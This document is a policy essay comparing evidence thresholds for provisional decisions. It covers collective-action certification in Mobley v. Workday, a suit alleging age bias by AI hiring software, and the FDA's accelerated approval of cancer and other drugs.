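The procedure comes from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. It allows workers to sue an employer on behalf of themselves and others who are "similarly situated", which is called a collective action. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over, uses the same procedure. Each person has to opt in by filing a written consent, whereas an ordinary class action for damages binds everyone in the class who does not opt out.

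People need to know about a collective lawsuit before they can opt in. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Sperling* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges may oversee how notice is sent to potential members, as long as the judges don't appear to endorse the claim. But Congress never defined "similarly situated", so lower courts had to decide how strong the evidence of similarity must be before notice goes out. Most adopted a two-step approach associated with *Lusardi v. Xerox*, a 1987 age-discrimination case in which a New Jersey court had provisionally certified a collective and later broken it up.

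The first step, called preliminary or conditional certification, has a low threshold. In *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described it as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". The judge mostly reads the complaint, takes its factual allegations as true, and asks whether they plausibly describe people who share some issue that matters to their claims. A few sworn statements may help, and contrary statements from the employer generally do not prevent certification.

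If the workers pass the first step, the only result is that potential members receive a court-approved notice. The employer pays nothing and does not have to change its practices.

Discovery then begins or continues, and each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Towards the end of discovery, the employer may ask the judge to decertify the collective. The judge then examines the evidence from both sides, much as on a motion for partial summary judgment, where a judge decides part of a case without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to settle. If the employer wins, the people who opted in leave the case and must sue individually. If the employer never files the motion, the collective goes on to trial, so the provisional measure stays in place by default.

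At both steps, the court considers whether the workers' claims are alike, not whether the employer harmed anyone. A collective can pass both steps and still lose at trial. A false alarm at the first step therefore means that notice goes to people who turn out not to share a claim, while a missed harm means that people with a good shared claim never learn of the suit.

### *Mobley v. Workday* at the first step

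Workday, a California company, sells personnel software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. PPC Land reports that he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 and let part of an amended one proceed that July, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice that appears neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Federal agencies are unlikely to pursue such a claim themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025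 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement.

In 2025, Mobley asked the court in *Plaintiff Derek L. Mobley's Notice of Motion and Motion for Conditional Certification* to let him notify other applicants over 40. He relied on his own allegations and on declarations from four people over 40 who had already opted in. They had sent hundreds of applications through Workday and were rejected almost every time, and each described at least one automated rejection from a job whose requirements they met.

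Workday responded that the applicants had no single policy in common because its product is highly configurable, customers can switch off or ignore any AI feature, and customers make the hiring decisions. It also said that the proposed notice would solicit claims and that it could not send the notice because it had no suitable applicant data.

Lin ruled for Mobley on 16 May 2025 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She had already found the disparate-impact claim plausible, so she now had to decide whether other applicants shared it. She concluded that they did, because whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages applicants over 40 has the same answer for all of them, even if some were better qualified than others and some employers paid the scores little attention.

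Lin dealt with the optional features by narrowing the group. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whose applications meet three conditions. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and that result must either have reached the employer or been an automatic rejection. The group excludes anyone the software rejected under a rule that the employer alone had written. Lin left the parties to work out what counts as a recommendation. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an application fits a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and it was unclear whether "good" would count.

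Workday had also objected to the number of people who would need to be notified, estimating that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from the people concerned.

### From notice to decertification

The argument for a low first threshold is that it gets notice out early, but in the Workday case it took another 200 days to settle how to send the notice.

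The two sides first disputed whether the collective included people scored by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in April 2024. Workday argued that HiredScore's product was separate and used different algorithms. In July 2025 Lin held that these people were included for now and that Workday's arguments belonged at the second step. The plaintiffs also wanted applicants to identify the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that publishing the list would hurt its customers and its competitive position. According to HR Dive, Lin accepted that disclosure could cause harm and had the list sent to an administrator. She approved the notice plan on 2 December 2025, nearly three years after Mobley sued. Employment Law Worldview reports that applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join.

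Discovery was slow too. In January 2026, a week before the deadline for a separate motion to certify a class, the plaintiffs asked for six more months and blamed Workday's late and incomplete production of documents. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin found strong signs that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had held Workday's customer list since October without subpoenaing a single customer, and had apparently left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. Workday did not dispute that it was still producing documents.

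Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* tracks the rulings that followed. In a decision reported on 1 June 2026, a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law. If an appeals court later rules that they cannot, the age collective will lose the claim its members share.

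The plaintiffs filed their motion for a class action on 14 September 2026, covering Black applicants, women and disabled people as well as those over 40. A class action would bind people who never chose to join, so it has no lenient first step and the plaintiffs must meet the stricter test from the start.

Workday opposed that motion on 10 November and moved the same day to decertify the age collective. More than 15,000 people had opted in by then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises both filings. Lin will hear the two motions on 9 March 2027, almost 22 months after she allowed the notice to go out.

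### What the evidence is worth so far

Mobley's record of rejection is weak evidence on its own, although it sounds damning. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports the plaintiffs' claim, citing a Workday witness, that in 2024 people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, a person who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of receiving none.

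One person's applications are not independent, though, because each uses much the same CV, and employers reject far more applicants for some jobs than for others. Also, if a million people each sent 100 applications at those odds, about 375 of them would be rejected every time by chance alone, and people with that experience are the most likely to sue.

The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that no human read the application, but weaker evidence that an AI feature rejected it. Workday's customers can set the software to reject anyone who, for example, says they will not relocate, and a rule like that can reject applicants at any hour.

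Workday's general defence is not much stronger. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. But a tool can disadvantage older people without using their age, because graduation dates and years of experience correlate with age. Testing for this requires statistics on the tool's results, which a description of its inputs does not provide.

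The plaintiffs' declarations in the November filings name 112 employers that had switched on one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues that the applicants report the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or silence. This comparison weakens the declarations as proof that AI caused the rejections, but it does little to show that the AI is harmless. The applicants joined the lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them, and if nearly every application in a sample failed, the sample can't show whether the software made things worse.

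Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of opt-ins there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The number of employers using the AI supports this. Fewer than one in five of the named employers had a challenged feature switched on, so somebody who applied to only one of them was probably never scored by the AI. But if the declarations are typical, most opt-ins sent many applications, and a person who applied to ten of those employers at random would have about an 87 per cent chance of reaching at least one that used it. Many opt-ins may well belong in the collective but be unable to prove it. Workday conceded in 2025 that, if a customer consents, it can look up the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant.

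A table of ages, scores and outcomes for a large number of applicants would settle the matter, but after nearly four years the plaintiffs do not have one. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age when deciding whom to notify. The analysis might be able to use them too, if enough applications state them. Workday told The American Bazaar in June 2026 that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Nobody outside the company can check that claim against the privileged data, which may or may not come from the same tests.

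### Why Judge Lin refused a sliding scale

In 2025 Workday asked for a higher first threshold, arguing that Mobley should have to offer more than allegations because the parties had already done some discovery. Lin understood this as a sliding scale, in which the plaintiff's burden grows with the amount of discovery completed, and refused to adopt it.

Lin gave two reasons against adjusting the plaintiff's burden to the share of evidence already exchanged. The first was that judges would have to estimate that share and would apply the standard inconsistently. She asked how much weight a defendant's evidence should carry when 20 per cent of discovery is done, what a plaintiff should have to prove at 90 per cent, and what a judge should do when the two sides disagree about how much is left. The second was what she called gamesmanship. A company could hold back damaging documents until after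 the ruling, or raise the plaintiff's burden by negotiating a long period of discovery before it. She thought Workday's own proposed schedule would have had that effect.

The point about consistency is sound against a sliding scale but has little force against other standards. Judges often weigh disputed evidence on an incomplete record, for example when deciding whether to grant a temporary order before trial. A fixed standard higher than plausibility would not require anyone to estimate percentages. The staged test for a chatbot in the previous section uses a fixed standard. Its provisional alarm comes at a likelihood ratio of 4 whether the reviewer has looked at 50 outputs or 5,000, because the ratio already includes the extra outputs. Raising the threshold merely because there were more data would count those outputs twice.

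That analogy also exposes a weakness in the lenient first step. Evidence can lower a likelihood ratio as well as raise it, but a judge who takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and largely sets aside the defendant's declarations counts only the evidence that raises it. This is tolerable when the defendant holds most of the evidence and has shown little of it. In May 2025 Workday had offered one declaration, four written answers and some extracts from depositions. This approach would be harder to defend if discovery were nearly over, because the judge could then go straight to the stricter test with little delay.

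The history of the case mostly supports Lin's point about withheld evidence. In its brief, Workday denied possessing or controlling applicants' data. At the hearing it acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features, and it did not dispute that it hosts the data or that its contracts allow access under a court order. A judge applying a sliding scale might have counted the denial in the brief against Mobley. The privilege ruling also supports Lin's point. Workday did nothing improper in claiming privilege, but the plaintiffs could not get the data that bear most directly on the question. A rule that expects more proof as discovery goes on would penalise them for lacking it.

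The two-step procedure only postpones this difficulty. Evidence that the plaintiffs could not get before the first step will also be missing at the second, where the threshold is higher and Workday can point to the gap, as it now does with age. A court can deal with withholding directly by ordering a party to produce documents, but the other side has to ask. In this case the plaintiffs' lawyers began one such request and never filed the further argument that the judge wanted. They may have felt less urgency because they had already won permission to send notice, but the court's orders do not establish why they were slow.

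### Four standards for sending notice

Other federal appeals courts have moved away from the lenient first step, each to a different place.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, abandoned two-step certification in *Swales v. KLLM Transport Services* (2021). The plaintiffs were truck drivers who said the company had wrongly classed them as independent contractors. The court told trial judges to scrutinise similarity rigorously from the start. A judge should identify the facts that matter to that question, order discovery on them, and send notice only to people whom the evidence shows to be similarly situated. The court reasoned that notifying anyone else stirs up litigation, which *Hoffmann-La Roche* forbids. It thus rejected staging, since applying the strict test first leaves little for a second step to decide.

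In *Clark v. A&L Homecare* (2023), a wage case brought by home-care workers, the Sixth Circuit considered both approaches and adopted neither. It thought the *Swales* standard was too strict because no judge could rule conclusively on people who were not yet in the case. But it also thought notice was too consequential to send on a modest showing. It therefore required plaintiffs to show a "strong likelihood" that the other workers are similarly situated, a phrase it borrowed from the law on temporary orders before trial. The court set this standard above what a party needs to create a genuine dispute of fact but, despite the wording, below "more probable than not".

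Like Mobley's case, the Seventh Circuit's *Richards v. Eli Lilly* (2025) is an age-discrimination case, this one about promotions at a drug company. Under its standard, plaintiffs must produce enough evidence to raise a material factual dispute over whether the workers are similarly situated, and the employer may submit evidence too. If a dispute remains, the judge can either send notice with it unresolved or first allow limited discovery and resolve it. This standard is closer than the others to what Workday wanted, because the judge has to consider how much evidence is outstanding and how quickly it could arrive.

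In *Harrington v. Cracker Barrel* (2025), a wage case against a restaurant chain, the Ninth Circuit kept its two steps instead of following one of these courts. But it held that a court in Arizona could not send notice to workers across the country inviting them to join a suit against a company based in Tennessee, because the court had no jurisdiction over claims with no connection to Arizona. That limit does not help Workday, because the plaintiffs sued it in its home state.

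| Appeals court | What plaintiffs need before notice goes out | Employer's evidence at that point | What is left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth (*Campbell*, *Harrington*) | Plausible allegations, perhaps with declarations | Largely set aside | A stricter test after discovery |
| Seventh (*Richards*) | Evidence that raises a material dispute over similarity | Considered | The dispute itself, unless the judge settles it first |
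| Sixth (*Clark*) | A strong likelihood of similarity | Considered | A final decision on those who join |
| Fifth (*Swales*) | Proof of similarity after targeted discovery | Considered in full | Very little |

On 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the question, so the threshold still depends on where the plaintiffs sue. Mobley's motion would very probably have failed under *Swales*, at least until he had evidence about which employers used which features. It might have succeeded under *Richards*, because Workday denied that it recommends or assesses anybody even though its own written answers describe a tool that uses AI to rate applicants for employers.

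### Settlement pressure and expiring claims

The main objection to a low first threshold is that notice can, as the Sixth Circuit observed in *Clark*, multiply the number of plaintiffs a hundredfold and so force the employer to settle.

Suppose that five workers each claim $4,000, so the employer could lose $20,000. After notice goes out, 500 more people join, and the potential loss rises to about $2 million. The employer thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so its expected loss is about $400,000. Discovery and trial will cost another $300,000 in lawyers' fees whatever the result. On average, any settlement below $700,000 is therefore cheaper than fighting, even though the employer probably did nothing wrong. Decertification offers limited protection because it comes after discovery, when the employer has already spent much of the $300,000. If employers settle before this second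 step, workers in practice have to meet only the first threshold, which these workers met with allegations.

An employer that did break the law faces the same financial pressure to settle, and in that case the pressure gets people their money sooner. A settlement is therefore not evidence of whether the employer broke the law. Not every company settles, and Workday is still contesting its case even though more than 15,000 people have opted in. Economists have formally modelled the possibility that some plaintiffs file weak suits in the hope of a settlement.

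Defenders of early notice reply that workers lose claims while they wait. Under the wage law, a worker can recover pay going back two years, or three if the violation was wilful, and the time limit keeps running until that worker files a consent, even if somebody else has already sued. Suppose an employer underpaid a worker by $50 a week until the worker left, on the day a colleague brought the suit. Under the two-year limit, a worker who joins six months later can still claim for 78 weeks, or $3,900. If the court spends a further year on discovery before allowing notice, the worker can claim for only 26 weeks, or $1,300. After two years, the worker can claim nothing. An employer facing a strict first threshold therefore saves money each month that the dispute over notice continues. Age-discrimination claims have different time limits, so this argument is weaker for the applicants in *Mobley*.

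Courts could address both sides' concerns by pausing the filing deadline while they consider whether to send notice, which lawyers call equitable tolling. A stricter first threshold would then delay workers' claims without causing them to expire. Judge John Bush agreed with the outcome in *Clark* but wrote separately to suggest that judges grant such pauses freely. The majority told trial judges only to decide quickly. Judges have traditionally reserved tolling for exceptional cases, and as long as they do, raising the first threshold also shortens the period for which workers can recover pay.

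### What the counts of rulings can show

Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, counts certification rulings in its annual review of class actions. In its counts, judges generally grant most first-step motions and rule on decertification much less often. The firm has a commercial interest in making these suits look threatening, but anyone can check its counts against the court rulings.

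The share of decertification motions that succeed is not a reliable measure of the share of notices that were false alarms. An employer may challenge a collective long after it passed the first step, as Workday did, so one year's decertification rulings do not come from the same year's grants. When such rulings are few, one or two different outcomes can also change the rate substantially. Employers also chose which collectives to challenge. The rate overstates how often the first step goes wrong if they filed only when they had a strong argument, and understates it if they settled cheaply with the weakest collectives before the second step.

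The gap between the many grants and the few decertification rulings is more informative. Even allowing for the mismatch in years, it suggests that most collectives that pass the first step never face the second. The settlement-pressure objection predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the first step mostly let through sound collectives that employers saw no point in challenging, or if plaintiffs dropped many cases after discovery went badly.

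A fall in the number of first-step rulings in the Sixth Circuit after *Clark* would be hard to interpret as a test of the stricter threshold, because it could have several explanations. *Clark* may have discouraged weak suits, which was its purpose, or good ones whose plaintiffs could not get the evidence in time. Some suits may have moved to other courts. A worker in Ohio can often sue a national employer in the state where it has its headquarters, under a more lenient standard, or use state wage law in a state court. Other suits may have settled before any ruling, or gone to private arbitration because the workers had signed agreements requiring it. Separating these explanations would require following a set of complaints from before and after 2023 through to the end, including those that never produced a ruling.

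## The FDA's accelerated approval of drugs

Researchers have followed cancer drugs under the FDA's accelerated approval programme from the lenient first step to the end, which nobody has done for a large set of collective lawsuits. The agency publishes the start and end dates of each failed cancer approval.

Accelerated approval uses a low first threshold to allow a product onto the market, whereas early action on AI harm would restrict one. A company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new drug, but it can offer a chatbot until somebody acts against it. For a drug regulator, a false alarm means keeping a good drug from patients, and a missed harm means letting them take one that injures them or does nothing for them. Accelerated approval shortens the wait for treatment and reduces false alarms, but it increases missed harms. A low first threshold for restricting AI systems would reduce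 missed harms but increase false alarms. An AI regulator can therefore learn from the FDA's record what happens to a provisional decision while everyone waits for better evidence, but not how often its own early restrictions would prove mistaken.

### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove in clinical trials that a drug works before they sell it. During the HIV epidemic, people were dying while those trials ran, and patients campaigned for a more flexible standard. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces accelerated approval to that crisis and credits it with early access to HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib.

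The pathway is open only to drugs for serious conditions that existing treatments do not handle well. It saves time by letting the first trial measure a surrogate endpoint instead of a clinical one. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumour on a scan, stands in for a clinical endpoint and can be measured earlier. Tumour size is a good surrogate if a drug lengthens life by shrinking the tumour. A correlation between smaller tumours and longer life is not enough to show this. Researchers have enough evidence of a causal link between LDL cholesterol and heart disease for the FDA to accept lower cholesterol as grounds for ordinary approval. For accelerated approval, the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

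The prediction can fail because the drug changes the marker without changing the course of the disease, or because it harms patients in a way the marker does not reflect. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of any survival gain to deaths caused by the treatment.

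Once the FDA grants accelerated approval, the company can sell the drug at a price it chooses, but it must also complete a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If not, the FDA may withdraw it. Each approval covers a particular use, called an indication, so a drug can lose one indication and keep others.

The first threshold excludes some products. In September 2026, the FDA indicated that the data so far on one lung cancer drug would not support accelerated approval, and Merck and Daiichi dropped their plan to seek it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*).

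### The fate of 167 cancer indications

Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, identified 167 cancer indications, for 113 drugs, that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61 per cent) to regular approval, 31 (19 per cent) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20 per cent) had been neither converted nor withdrawn.

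The 19 per cent is not the error rate of the first threshold, because 34 indications are still open and some of the withdrawn drugs may have worked. The share withdrawn will stay at 19 per cent if the FDA converts all the open indications, and rise to 39 per cent if it converts none. Among the 133 settled indications, it is 23 per cent. Tibau and colleagues attribute 12 of the 31 withdrawals to a lack of benefit and ten to concerns about safety or efficacy, but in the other nine the company had produced no confirmatory data.

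The evidence at the first stage was thin. The median trial behind the 133 settled indications had 130 patients, and two thirds of the trials had no comparison group. Most trials measured the response rate, which is the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. A trial without a comparison group can measure this reasonably well, because tumours seldom shrink without treatment, but it can't show whether the drug helped patients live longer.

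To see whether the failures could have been identified in advance, Tibau and colleagues scored each first trial on a European scale of clinical benefit. Indications with a low score had about 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal, although the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 14.3. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a companion study by the same research group (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives the scores of the indications that the FDA later converted to full approval. These scores make it possible to calculate the effect of raising the first threshold to refuse drugs with low scores. The higher threshold would have kept out 24 of the 29 withdrawn indications that had a score, but it would also have held back 62 of the 101 converted ones, or between two and three for each failure it stopped.

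### When the confirmatory trial starts late

For a quarter of the settled indications, the confirmatory trial was not under way when the FDA granted accelerated approval. The table combines the two studies, and its withdrawal counts are the totals in the first study minus the conversions in the companion study.

| Confirmatory trial at the time of approval | Converted | Median years to conversion | Withdrawn | Median years to withdrawal |
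|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | 81 | 2.8 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Not under way | 21 | 5.6 | 12 | 7.3 |

The gap between 3.8 and 7.3 years is large, but the longer figure is based on only 12 indications, and the middle half of them took between 2.7 and 9.8 years.

Starting the trial early may also not fully explain the difference, because a company that trusts its drug has more reason to test it promptly. In the companion study, drugs shown to lengthen survival reached full approval after a median of 2.2 years, against 3.7 for the rest. Drugs with a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without one. The first study initially found lower odds of withdrawal where the trial had already begun, but that result lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

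Part of the delay arises because provisional approval itself makes the confirmatory evidence harder to collect, as the case of Folotyn illustrates. The FDA gave this lymphoma drug accelerated approval in 2009, before any confirmatory trial was under way. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else, and enrolment became harder still as Folotyn became part of standard care. The maker had also not settled on a dose for use with other drugs, and the product changed hands in 2019. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the current confirmatory trial will finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

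An AI regulator could face a similar problem. If it limits long chatbot conversations for everyone, researchers will no longer be able to compare people who have them with people who don't. The regulator would have to start the study before imposing the limit, or impose the limit in some places first.

### Lives gained and years lost

Early access has helped many people. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2022 the accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients. That averages about three and a half months each, though some patients gained years and others gained nothing. According to its maker, Keytruda, an immunotherapy that markedly improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma, reached patients about three years sooner. Any such estimate depends on how much later the drugs would have arrived through standard approval, which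 nobody could observe.

Among patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, about 17 per cent of those who took a cancer drug under accelerated approval took one that later lost that approval. From 2017 to 2019, Medicare spent $224 million on ten cancer drugs for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew. The health department's inspector general found that, of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials past their original completion dates. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose value was still unknown because their confirmatory trials were overdue.

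The table allows a rough estimate of how late trials affect the balance, if we treat the medians as averages and assume that every indication had the same number of patients. Where the trial was under way, patients had 225 drug-years of early access to treatments that the FDA later converted and 72 drug-years of access to treatments that failed, or about three to one. Where it was not under way, the figures were 117 and 88, or about four to three.

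Even this makes the late trials look better than they were, because much of the "early" access is time that companies wasted. If those trials had finished as fast as the others, the good drugs would have needed only 58 drug-years of provisional approval, while patients spent 88 drug-years on the drugs that failed. A year on a failed drug may do more or less harm than a year on a good drug does good, depending on the drug, but a late trial makes the tradeoff worse either way.

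### Makena, Aduhelm and Elevidys

Three disputed approvals show where the second stage can break down.

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, notes that the evidence came from a trial of 463 women. Doctors hoped that fewer premature births would mean fewer sick and dying babies, and the FDA required a second trial to check this. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2023), that trial did not show a reduction in illness and death among newborns. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval on 5 October 2020, according to an FDA account of the case. The maker, Covis, asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. Makena stayed approved during the 30 months between the proposal and the withdrawal. A company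 can gain time by objecting when the default rule leaves its product on the market until the agency has answered every objection.

The problem with Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, arose at the first stage. Its maker, Biogen, had applied for ordinary approval and already had trial results on patients' mental decline. The FDA's outside advisers voted against approval. In June 2021 the agency instead granted accelerated approval, on the ground that the drug clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Three of the advisers resigned after the decision.

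A surrogate is useful when nobody has yet measured the outcome itself. Here the trials had measured it and the results had not persuaded the advisers, so the plaque readings were weaker evidence on a question the company had already tested directly. Even without those results, the plaque readings would not have been strong evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight plaque-clearing antibodies that reached large trials, of which only two showed any sign of slowing cognitive decline. Defenders of the decision could point to a fatal disease with almost no treatments and a plausible theory of its cause. That argument supports a low first threshold for drugs with little clinical data, but it does not justify applying that threshold to a drug that has just fallen short of the higher one.

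Medicare responded by refusing unconditional coverage for this class of drug and paying only if further clinical data were collected. A payer can therefore set a stricter evidence threshold than the regulator that licenses a product.

Elevidys is a $3.2 million gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that wastes the muscles and usually kills patients by early adulthood. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk. The approval relied on a surrogate measure, the level of micro-dystrophin, a shortened form of the muscle protein these patients lack. Anbil (2026) recounts in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* that several of the agency's review teams objected and that Peter Marks, then head of its centre for biological products, approved the therapy anyway.

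In the confirmatory trial, boys given Elevidys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and boys given a placebo improved by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. In June 2024 the FDA nevertheless gave Elevidys full approval for patients who could walk. It also extended accelerated approval to those who could not, again over the objections of three review teams. After two patients who could not walk died of liver failure in 2025, the agency asked the maker, Sarepta, to stop shipments. In November it removed patients who cannot walk from the label and added a boxed warning.

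There is a reasonable case for the 2024 decision, since missing a statistical threshold does not prove that a drug has no effect, and treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as the time they took to stand up, which their families valued. But Sarepta had not designed the trial to test those measures, and reviewers thought the improvements might be due to chance. If the agency can choose which results count after seeing them, a company can win approval for a drug that failed the test it agreed to. The treatment is also irreversible. Patients can stop taking a pill if the FDA withdraws it, but they cannot undo a gene therapy after the infusion.

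### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, after the Aduhelm controversy, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval or within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports.

The act also created a faster procedure for withdrawal. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Accelerated approval*, lists four grounds on which the FDA may use it:

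- The company has not met its obligations to study the drug after approval.
- The confirmatory trial fails to show a benefit.
- Other evidence shows that the drug does not meet the requirements for safety and effectiveness.
- The company promotes the drug with false or misleading information.

The first of these addresses cases where the evidence is never produced, because the agency no longer has to wait for a trial that the company is not running. The agency may use this power but is not required to. Sarepta's Exondys 51, another Duchenne drug, won accelerated approval in 2016 although it raised dystrophin to less than 1 per cent of the normal level and key FDA staff had wanted at least 10 per cent. The company missed its deadline for confirmatory data, and in April 2026 Kaltenboeck and colleagues reported that it was still selling the drug.

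The FDA has been slow to write the detailed rules. According to Tobolowsky and Butler (2024) in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, Congress wanted draft guidance on withdrawals by June 2024 and a final version within a year of the end of public comment. The draft appeared in December 2024 and comments closed in February 2025, so the final version was due in February 2026. Anbil wrote in May 2026 that the agency had still not published it. The agency's web page for FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) also still labelled it "Draft" that month. Under that draft, a trial is under way if it has a realistic completion date, has begun enrolling patients, and is making progress towards finishing on time.

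The statute gives the FDA these powers, so it can use them without final guidance. It has also made exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial.

Pepaxto, a treatment for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma, was the first drug to go through the faster withdrawal procedure. The FDA had granted it accelerated approval on 26 February 2021, based on response rates in 97 patients who had few options left. Ten weeks later its maker, Oncopeptides, submitted the main results of a confirmatory trial in which 495 patients were randomly assigned to Pepaxto or another drug. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) records that Pepaxto failed to delay the cancer and that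 median survival was about five months shorter with it. The company then reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group, contrary to the analysis plan it had agreed with the agency, and concluded that the trial had succeeded.

The FDA warned doctors about the drug in July 2021. The company asked to withdraw it that October, then changed its mind in January 2022. The agency's advisers voted 14 to 2 against the drug in September 2022. The FDA proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023 and completed it 231 days later, on 23 February 2024. The same process took 11 months for Avastin and 30 months for Makena.

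The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the seven months began 26 months after the agency received the trial results. In total, the FDA took more than 33 months to withdraw the drug after receiving results that showed it had failed. By then, nobody was marketing Pepaxto in the United States, according to AHA's *FDA withdraws accelerated approval of myeloma drug*. Tobolowsky and Butler add that the act sets no time limits for the steps in the procedure, and that this case probably went faster because the advisers had already met.

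The Pepaxto case also shows the importance of the burden of proof at the second threshold. The evidence that the drug shortened lives was inconclusive. The trial's best estimate was a 10 per cent higher death rate, but the confidence interval ran from 15 per cent lower to 44 per cent higher. If the law had required the FDA to prove harm, the agency might well have lost, but it had to show only that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit. A regulator that restricts an AI product on early evidence could end up with an equally inconclusive study, and the second stage will not settle the matter unless the rules specify in advance whether the restriction would then stay in place.

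Marks, who had overruled reviewers to approve Elevidys, also decided the Pepaxto appeal. In February 2024 he ruled against Pepaxto, whose confirmatory trial had failed. Four months later, the FDA gave Elevidys full approval even though its trial had also failed. The evidence differed, since patients on Pepaxto seemed to die sooner, while boys on Elevidys did slightly better than those on placebo. Still, the reform left the FDA free to decide case by case whether a missed endpoint was decisive.

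**Other withdrawals.** Withdrawals began rising before the reform. FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of cancer indications that have lost accelerated approval, had 31 entries in May 2026. Six date from before 2020, 16 from 2020 to 2022, and nine from the two years after the act, with none from 2025. Companies usually give up an indication when the FDA asks, and had formally contested only three proposed withdrawals by April 2026, so the faster procedure may matter mostly as a threat. In April 2026 the FDA withdrew an indication for the lymphoma drug Xpovio, the first cancer withdrawal since 2024 according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). A month earlier, Ipsen had announced that it was withdrawing its lymphoma drug Tazverik after patients in a follow-up trial developed new blood cancers (OncLive, 2026).

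Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis showing that the average time to withdrawal for cancer drugs fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Some of that fall may be an artefact. If the analysis groups drugs by year of approval, the later average leaves out withdrawals that have yet to happen. A drug approved in 2019, for example, would count only if it was withdrawn within five years.

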